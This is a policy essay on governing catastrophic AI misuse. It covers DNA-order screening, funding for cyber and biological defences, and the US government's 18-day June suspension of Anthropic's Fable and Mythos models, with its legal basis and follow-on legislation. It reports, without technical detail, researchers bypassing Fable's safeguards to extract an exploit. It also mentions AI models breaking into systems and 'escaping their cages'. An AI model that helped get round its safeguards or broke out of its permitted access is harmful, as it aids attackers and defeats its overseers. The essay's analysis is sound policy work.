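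Companies also disagree about how long to keep access limited. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai restricted access temporarily, while OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most cyber-capable models. In *Thoughts on Governing Catastrophic AI Misuse Risk*, a forum post mainly about biology, Ben_N (2026) argues for controlling physical materials first, giving defenders early access, and restricting everyone else only as a last resort. He would set a stricter standard for publishing a model's parameters. He also worries that outsiders will have less warning of what is coming if developers keep using a model internally while the public waits.

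### Developers in other countries

An American law on safety testing can't compel Chinese companies such as Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek to do anything in China, but they have shown some restraint voluntarily. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's parameters for two weeks in August to work on safety and security, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that Moonshot measured its model's ability to write working attacks and reduced it before publishing the parameters. AISI still found the model about as capable as Mythos 5, so the model kept much of that ability even after the reduction.

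A government has some power over where people run foreign models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and would need more than a terabyte of memory even when heavily compressed, so most criminals would have to rent servers. The state could require cloud companies to check who rents their servers and to respond to signs of an attack. This would mean more monitoring of computing power, which Ball dislikes, and it wouldn't cover servers abroad. It also might not work for long. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

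Limits on American developers delay foreign attackers for about as long as open-weight models take to catch up. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan add that a single technical breakthrough could make training much cheaper and shorten that delay. Fixing the vulnerabilities in a hospital's network, by contrast, makes it harder to attack whichever country the model came from.

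DNA screening, like limits on AI developers, depends on foreign cooperation. Even if every American supplier checked its orders, an attacker could look for a careless supplier abroad, and the resulting disease could still reach the United States. Masks and disease surveillance would protect people at home without such cooperation.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories buy much of their DNA from companies that make it to order. Since 2009, many large suppliers have voluntarily screened orders by comparing each one with a database of dangerous sequences and checking that the customer has a legitimate use for the DNA.

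The rules in the United States, the European Union and Britain have depended heavily on voluntary action:

- In 2024 the Biden administration told researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that policy within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. In early 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill to make screening compulsory for suppliers, whoever the customer is. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, welcomed the first serious bipartisan legislation of this kind.
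- The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act, which needs the approval of the European Parliament and national governments.
- The British government published guidance in October 2024 that suppliers are free to ignore.

Tests suggest that requiring suppliers to screen orders would not be enough unless somebody checked how well they did it. In an exercise that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers filled orders that should have raised questions. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that screening software often missed dangerous proteins that AI tools had redesigned. After its makers updated it, the software missed about 3 per cent of the designs most likely to work. More recently, SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* found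 that general-purpose AI models could also produce designs that evade screening.

The Microsoft test is an encouraging sign that suppliers can improve quickly once someone finds a weakness. The MIT exercise is a better guide to how they behaved in practice, though it came before most of the current proposals. A law that included regular test purchases would deal with both problems, because inspectors could find suppliers with out-of-date software as well as those that weren't checking at all.

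### Who pays for defences

Public spending on cyber defence has been small for the number of organisations it is meant to protect. The 2021 infrastructure law gave American state and local governments $1 billion for cybersecurity over four years. The country has about 90,000 local governments, so an equal split would have given each of them less than $2,800 a year. President Biden requested another $1.3 billion in his 2025 budget to help hospitals, but Congress didn't provide it. In January 2026 the British government announced £210 million to improve the security of its public services.

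The record on biological defence is mixed. Britain committed £1 billion in 2025 to a biosecurity centre that deals mainly with animal diseases. In August of that year the US health department cancelled 22 vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million because it had lost confidence in the mRNA technology they used. NTI reported in spring 2026 that changes to federal funding were still disrupting American work on biosecurity. Countries have neglected even cheap, simple equipment such as masks. When COVID-19 arrived, the American national stockpile held about 1 per cent of the 3.5 billion masks that officials thought a severe pandemic might require.

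DNA screening, like outbreak detection, is a public good. A supplier that screens pays for software and staff and loses some customers, while the benefit goes to everyone who might otherwise have been infected. A competitor that skips the checks can charge less. The argument for state intervention is weaker for a bank, because repairing its systems mainly protects its own money. A water company or hospital is in between, because much of the harm from a shutdown would fall on residents and patients.

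The argument for defences over limits on developers therefore still relies on a market failure. The main difference is that taxpayers usually pay for public defences, while developers and their customers pay for limits on models. A tax like the one Pan and Cheng suggest could make developers pay for the defences too.

### Two imperfect layers

Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year that someone attempts an attack that would succeed if nothing stood in the way. Model safeguards stop a share a of such attempts, and defences such as screening stop a share b of those that remain. The yearly chance of a successful attack is then

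1% × (1 − a) × (1 − b).

If safeguards stop half of the attempts and defences stop 60 per cent, the results are as follows.

| Protection | Yearly chance of a successful attack |
|---|---|
| Neither layer | 1% |
| Safeguards only | 0.5% |
| Defences only | 0.4% |
| Both layers, independent | 0.2% |
| Both layers, but skilled attackers tend to beat both | 0.32% |

The value of improving one layer depends on how much gets past the other. Defences that stop another 10 per cent of attempts reduce the yearly chance by 0.05 percentage points when safeguards stop half. If attackers can use an open-weight model with no working safeguards, the same improvement reduces it by 0.1 points. Defences therefore become more valuable as open models catch up.

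The calculation assumes that an attacker who gets past the safeguards is just as likely as any other attacker to get past the defences. That is unlikely, because skilled attackers are better at both. The table's last row assumes that half of the attackers are unskilled and that each layer stops 90 per cent of them. Safeguards stop only 10 per cent of the skilled half, and defences stop 30 per cent. Each layer stops the same overall share of attackers as before, but an attack is 60 per cent more likely to succeed.

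AI can also weaken both layers at once. SecureBio's result suggests that an attacker with an unrestricted model might have a better chance of getting past DNA screening. If such a model reduced the share of attempts stopped by defences from 60 to 30 per cent, the chance of a successful attack with no working safeguards would rise from 0.4 to 0.7 per cent.

Restricting models and strengthening defences can also reinforce each other, which is a good reason to do both. For example, staged access to a model can give defenders time to fix vulnerabilities. A developer that notices a customer planning a biological attack could warn the authorities, who could then alert DNA suppliers.

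### What would settle the matter

The choice depends on what each improvement costs. GovAI's epidemic estimate implies a loss of $11.6 trillion. Under the assumptions above for independent layers, stopping another 10 per cent of attempts would then be worth up to about $5.8 billion a year through better defences, or up to $4.6 billion through safeguards. If the yearly chance of an attempt were 0.01 per cent instead of 1 per cent, these values would fall to $58 million and $46 million. Compulsory DNA screening might still be worth its cost in that case, but holding back every new model for months almost certainly would not.

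Better measurements could narrow the dispute:

- An open-weight gap of more than a year would make limits on developers much more useful, because hospitals could finish repairs and governments could build up stocks of equipment. A gap of a few weeks would leave very little time for either. Biology needs a measurement as careful as those for cyber tasks.
- Regular test purchases would show what share of dangerous orders DNA suppliers stop. If nearly all of them failed, as in the MIT exercise, people should put little trust in screening until it improved.
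- After the next staged release, investigators could count how many of the flaws that defenders found were still open in hospitals and utilities when an equivalent open model appeared. If most were, money for installing repairs would do more good than a longer delay.
- Tests of safeguards should record whether people whom one model refuses simply get the same help from another. The share of attempts that a single company's safeguards stop could be close to zero even if they never fail.

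## Whether governments can act well and within limits

State intervention requires officials to inspect DNA suppliers, test safeguards and decide when a model is too dangerous to sell. If they do these jobs badly, they may leave people worse off than careless companies would. The main test so far of how governments use such powers came on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use its new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

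### Eighteen days in June

Fable and Mythos share the same underlying system. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos, which has fewer, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to show how to exploit one of them.

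The letter arrived at 5.21 on a Friday evening and took effect at once. It covered foreigners in the United States and abroad, including some of Anthropic's staff. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The government and Anthropic described the danger very differently. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, relays the government's account from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Sacks said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and the company had refused. He also said the bypass could turn Fable into a working cyber weapon. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique that exposed minor flaws. It later found that several weaker models could identify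 the same flaws, and that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration.

If Anthropic's tests are right, the order kept very little from attackers. But officials had reason to worry about more than those flaws. Fable has the abilities of Mythos behind its safeguards, and Anthropic expects that somebody will eventually find a way past them that works for many kinds of attack. An official who had just learned of one gap couldn't know how many others there were. That was a good reason to test the safeguards urgently, but not to lock out Anthropic's foreign engineers, who might have been needed to repair them.

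No other department reviewed the order before it went out. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that no such review was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but they don't have to approve a letter telling a company that it needs one. Members asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny it, but said the government based the order on its own evaluation of the risks.

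On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let certain trusted organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos again. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable became publicly available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic says that government testers at CAISI examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the testers did think the old safeguards were that strong, the order is hard to defend on technical grounds.

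The shutdown also did harm beyond Anthropic. A commentary from CEPA argues that it hurt the cyber defenders who had been using the models, and one in Lawfare argues that the loss of trust among foreign customers will be difficult to repair. Japan's leading AI lab was soon advertising a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". If such customers move to open-weight models, Washington will have less influence over what they use.

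### Whether the order was lawful

Congress wrote export law mainly for things that cross borders, but under the rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by private letter, without public consultation. It had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

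The main legal question is whether someone who types a question into Fable and reads the answer has received any technology. The user never gets the model's trained parameters. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which Commerce treated the use of software over the internet as outside export controls. In January the House passed a bill to bring remote access under those controls, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

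Commerce could reply that a rival can train its own model on Fable's answers, so access gives away some of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions this argument. The rule on releases to foreigners inside the country already exempts a program's machine-readable form, even though an engineer can reconstruct the original code from it with a lot of work.

The order was also much broader than one of the rules it cited, which concerns military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The order applied equally to a Canadian paralegal and a Chinese intelligence officer. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have it thrown out (The Next Web, 2026). Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which gave the court less reason to rule on the order, so officials can still claim the power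 to impose such controls. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

Some people suspected that a grudge against Anthropic was behind the June Fable order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that nobody had explained why Commerce singled out Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon over its blacklisting. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. In the Pentagon dispute, a federal judge wrote of the government's justification for its actions that "The record is slim" (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). But within two weeks of the Fable order, officials had also asked OpenAI to limit its release of GPT-5.6, so they can't have been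 concerned only with Anthropic.

### What the written rules have achieved

The alternative to private letters is rules that a company can read in advance. Few such rules have been in force long enough to judge.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January | Published safety frameworks of uneven quality |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts on 1 January 2027 | None yet |
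| Illinois's audit law | Audits start in January 2028 | None yet |
| EU AI Act | Enforcement powers since 2 August | Questions to companies, with formal investigations reportedly planned |
| CAISI testing | Voluntary | Tests of models and safeguards |
| Executive order of 2 June | Voluntary | OpenAI's limited first release of GPT-5.6 |
| Great American AI Act | Draft published in June | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July, not law | None |

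California has the longest record. Bullock observes that Elon Musk's company xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a short, general framework, although Musk often warns that superintelligence could end humanity. The state has no realistic way to demand a better one. Only the attorney general can enforce the act (McGuireWoods 2025), and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than a millionth of Anthropic's value after its first day of trading.

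The summer's accidents also exposed gaps in SB 53's reporting rule. The rule covers a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer, but it may not cover a break-in that only exposes data. The 15-day limit runs from the day a company discovers an incident, so although the rule punishes companies for hiding incidents they know about, it gives them little reason to look for others. Anthropic didn't discover its models' break-ins until it searched its records months later.

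The European Commission can impose much larger penalties. The Next Web reported in August that the Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum. The Commission hasn't yet shown that it will use these powers, and the possible exemption for research could keep it from punishing accidents during testing.

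In the United States, federal testing depends on agreements that companies can decline. Hatheway (2026) reports in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that CAISI extended its agreements in May beyond Anthropic and OpenAI to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. President Trump's executive order of 2 June called for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to models up to 30 days before release and help choose trusted partners for early use. In Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, a writer who supports government oversight of AI complains that the administration bypassed this framework ten days after the order to act against Fable.

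The Fable order also changed what it means for a company to cooperate voluntarily. When a congressman asked Kessler how the government could get the next company to come forward, Kessler referred to the tools he could use against companies that didn't follow the executive order. OpenAI agreed to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group whose names it had shared with officials. The arrangement may have been sensible, but it was partly backed by a power with no published limits.

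Congress has not yet provided those limits. The Great American AI Act, a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would bar states for three years from "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. Bullock considers its federal safety rules the best yet proposed, but he opposes the draft as written. He thinks courts would read the ban broadly, striking down some laws on deepfakes and perhaps on children's chatbots, and blocking whatever states would otherwise pass in the next three years.

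In July Obernolte and colleagues introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act. They drew it from the earlier draft, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). A summary by PolicyRisk lists yearly audits, incident reports and an emergency power for the commerce secretary to suspend models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk. By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). At the end of November Amodei was still calling for a federal statute. Any bill that hasn't passed by 3 January will lapse with this Congress.

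### Rules that suit the largest companies

When Ball and Buchanan called for compulsory audits in the *New York Times*, The Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat* accused them of helping Anthropic keep out competitors. On this view, an audit costs about the same for any company, so Anthropic can easily pay for one but a company of seven engineers in Austin can't. The article also noted that Buchanan is an outside adviser to Anthropic, which the *Times* had disclosed. OpenAI has since endorsed the FRONTIER Act, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, as a critic would expect if the act protected OpenAI from rivals.

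The seven engineers probably have nothing to fear from these laws. California's heaviest duties begin at $500 million in annual revenue, and the FRONTIER Act's requirements also vary with a developer's size. Relative to revenue, the burden is greatest for a company that has just grown large enough to be covered. If audits and paperwork cost $10 million a year, that would be 2 per cent of revenue for a company earning $500 million, but only 0.02 per cent for one earning $50 billion. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, compares this burden to a tollbooth at the entrance to the frontier. It is small beside the cost of training a frontier model, which already keeps out nearly every start-up.

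Khan's more serious concern is how OpenAI defines safety. In June the company proposed a federal framework covering cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and AI that improves itself. The framework leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud and lost jobs, which most existing AI regulation addresses. Khan finds this scope defensible, because it covers the catastrophic risks, but also convenient for the companies. OpenAI also wants the federal rules to replace state laws on the same risks. Ball's narrow exception could therefore serve the industry he wants overseen, particularly if Congress overrides broader state laws in exchange for it, as Teachout fears.

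The details of OpenAI's proposal also favour developers. CAISI would test models before release but couldn't block them, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed its deadline. Anthropic proposed a few days later that the government should be able to block or reverse a release, so the two companies can't both be getting the rules they want.

Private bargaining gives large companies advantages too. While the government was deciding whether to restore Fable, Anthropic prepared a list of promises that included early access to its models, staff to help government testers, substantial computing power, and threat reports before publication. A smaller developer would have had less to offer. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and had no obvious reason to harm it, but under a secret procedure a hostile competitor could make a similar report. Open rules with public consultation don't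 prevent capture, but they let outsiders see what each party asked for. The fear of capture is therefore a better argument against governing by private letter than against a statute.

### What officials can and can't judge

AI companies have most of the expertise. Hatheway reports that private owners hold nearly 80 per cent of the world's AI computing power and that almost 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Even METR, an independent nonprofit, relies on developers for access to their models and receives computing credits from them.

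Governments can nonetheless do good technical work. AISI built the hardest of the cyber tests described earlier, and CAISI's assessments of Chinese models are among the best evidence on how far open-weight models lag. Officials have more trouble interpreting results. In June there was no agreed scale for how serious a safeguard failure was, so one side could speak of a cyber weapon and the other of routine bug-finding.

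Anthropic is now drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It scores a bypass on four things:

- how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools, including weaker models;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how much work it takes to turn it into an attack;
- how easily others could find it.

Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score close to zero on the first criterion. That seems the right thing to measure, but the companies under scrutiny are writing the scale. A government with enough experts could write its own.

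Khan points out that researchers have no accepted way to measure some dangers, such as loss of control or how far AI is improving itself. Agreeing on definitions can also take years. In 2022, Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, and four years later officials still hadn't settled which incidents companies must report. If Congress cancelled state laws immediately and CAISI then needed several years to develop its tests, there would be little enforcement in the meantime.

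Bullock wants Congress to start building that expertise now, and the Great American AI Act would give CAISI $100 million a year. If CAISI matched the $400,000 that Karpf saw Anthropic advertise for entry-level jobs, the money would pay for 250 people and leave nothing for computing. CAISI could offer less and still attract some people who want to work in public service, but the sum is modest for the job.

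More money also won't help if senior officials have other priorities. Kessler's bureau is asking for a 147 per cent increase in its enforcement budget. Yet according to S&P Global, as of July the bureau had added no one to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008.

Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, would treat an audit as approved if the government didn't respond in time, as American merger law does with mergers, to protect companies from slow officials. An overworked agency would then let models through by default. That is tolerable for a model whose tests show little danger, but a model that can break into well-defended networks should have to wait for an answer.

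### Powers that outlast the emergency

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that American government grew during wars and depressions and never shrank all the way back afterwards. One reason is that people get used to the new powers and stop objecting to them. Emergency export controls and federal terrorism insurance both proved less temporary than they first looked, though both may be good policies. When the main export statute lapsed in 2001, President George W. Bush declared a national emergency to keep the rules in force, and presidents renewed it every year until Congress passed a new statute in 2018. Federal terrorism insurance began in 2002 as a three-year programme, and Congress has just voted to extend it to 2034.

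The order against Fable lasted only 18 days, which seems to count against Higgs, but the government has given up nothing else. The July break-ins then brought demands for more government power. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026) calls for a way to shut AI models down.

The order also supports Ball's view that the state will intervene anyway. It came from an administration that had boasted of removing restrictions on AI, so electing politicians who dislike regulation evidently does little to prevent intervention.

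A new law limits the government only if officials can't use an older power to get around it. Suppose Congress lets the commerce secretary suspend dangerous models under strict conditions but leaves the power to send export letters unchanged. Officials who couldn't meet the conditions could send a letter instead, so the law would add a power without restricting any. Beier and MacCarthy therefore want Congress to hold export orders to the same standards as the rest of its AI rules. Without such a clause, a libertarian who accepted everything Ball says about catastrophes would still be right to oppose the bill.

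The law should also offer a milder remedy than a shutdown. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the government has no standard way to evaluate a model and no proportionate remedy when it finds a problem. In the Fable case, officials could have ordered Anthropic to block the requests in question while it worked on a fix, which is roughly what Anthropic's eventual filter did.

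### Whether a threshold keeps the exception narrow

The FRONTIER Act, like California's law, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. An official applying it before a disaster can't count the harm, as investigators can afterward, and has to imagine the event and estimate its likelihood. The threshold doesn't specify how likely the event must be. The NotPetya cyberattack exceeded the damage figure without any help from AI, and almost any model that is good at hacking could conceivably help someone do that much damage.

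If losing Fable cost each of 100 million users $1 a day, an 18-day shutdown would cost them $1.8 billion. That shutdown would do more harm than good even if it were certain to prevent a $1 billion attack. For a $100 billion attack, it would be worthwhile only if it lowered the chance of the attack by at least 1.8 percentage points. A law that considers only the size of the harm would allow the shutdown in both cases, however small the chance of an attack.

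Officials could not plausibly use the threshold to justify intervening over a biased hiring tool or a chatbot that gives bad tax advice, and that is much of what Ball wants from it. But it does little to stop them from overreacting to cyber and biological risks, where they will be most tempted to overreact. The word "imminent" in the FRONTIER Act's emergency power may restrain them more than any casualty threshold, if judges require evidence that a threat is imminent.

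Congress could tighten the test by requiring officials to state in writing how likely the harm is and how much the model adds to what attackers can already do. The second requirement would have given Anthropic its best defence in June, because weaker models could find the same flaws. California's exclusion for publicly available information wouldn't have helped, because it covers only information available from sources other than AI models. Congress could also make orders expire after 30 days unless a court renewed them.

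However, comparing each model only with its rivals can miss a gradual increase in hacking ability. If every new model is slightly better at hacking than the last one on sale, none will add enough to justify stopping it, but the total increase over two years could be enormous. Officials would also need to compare new models with a fixed baseline.

### What enforcement could show

California will publish anonymised figures on safety incidents from 2027. If they include accidents that companies hadn't already announced, compulsory reporting is revealing more than voluntary disclosure did. A count near zero, after a year in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all admitted to failures, would suggest that the law defines incidents too narrowly or that companies aren't looking for them. If a company were fined for a misleading framework and others then improved theirs, that would be stronger evidence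 in the law's favour.

The European investigations will test whether regulators can keep up. If Chilson and Thierer are right that a model may be obsolete in 10 to 15 months, a ruling that takes three years will concern a product that hardly anyone uses. The ruling could still change how companies test their models, since testing practices last longer than any one model.

The next order to block a release will be the most useful evidence of whether governments can use that power well and within limits. The case for intervention would be stronger if officials published their reasons, held every company with a similar model to the same standard, and won in court. It would be much weaker if the order again targeted a company in a dispute with the administration and again relied on secret evidence.

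A long period without orders wouldn't prove that officials were showing restraint, because companies might be complying with private requests, as OpenAI did. To find out, Congress would have to make agencies report every time they asked a company to delay or restrict a release, even if no order followed.
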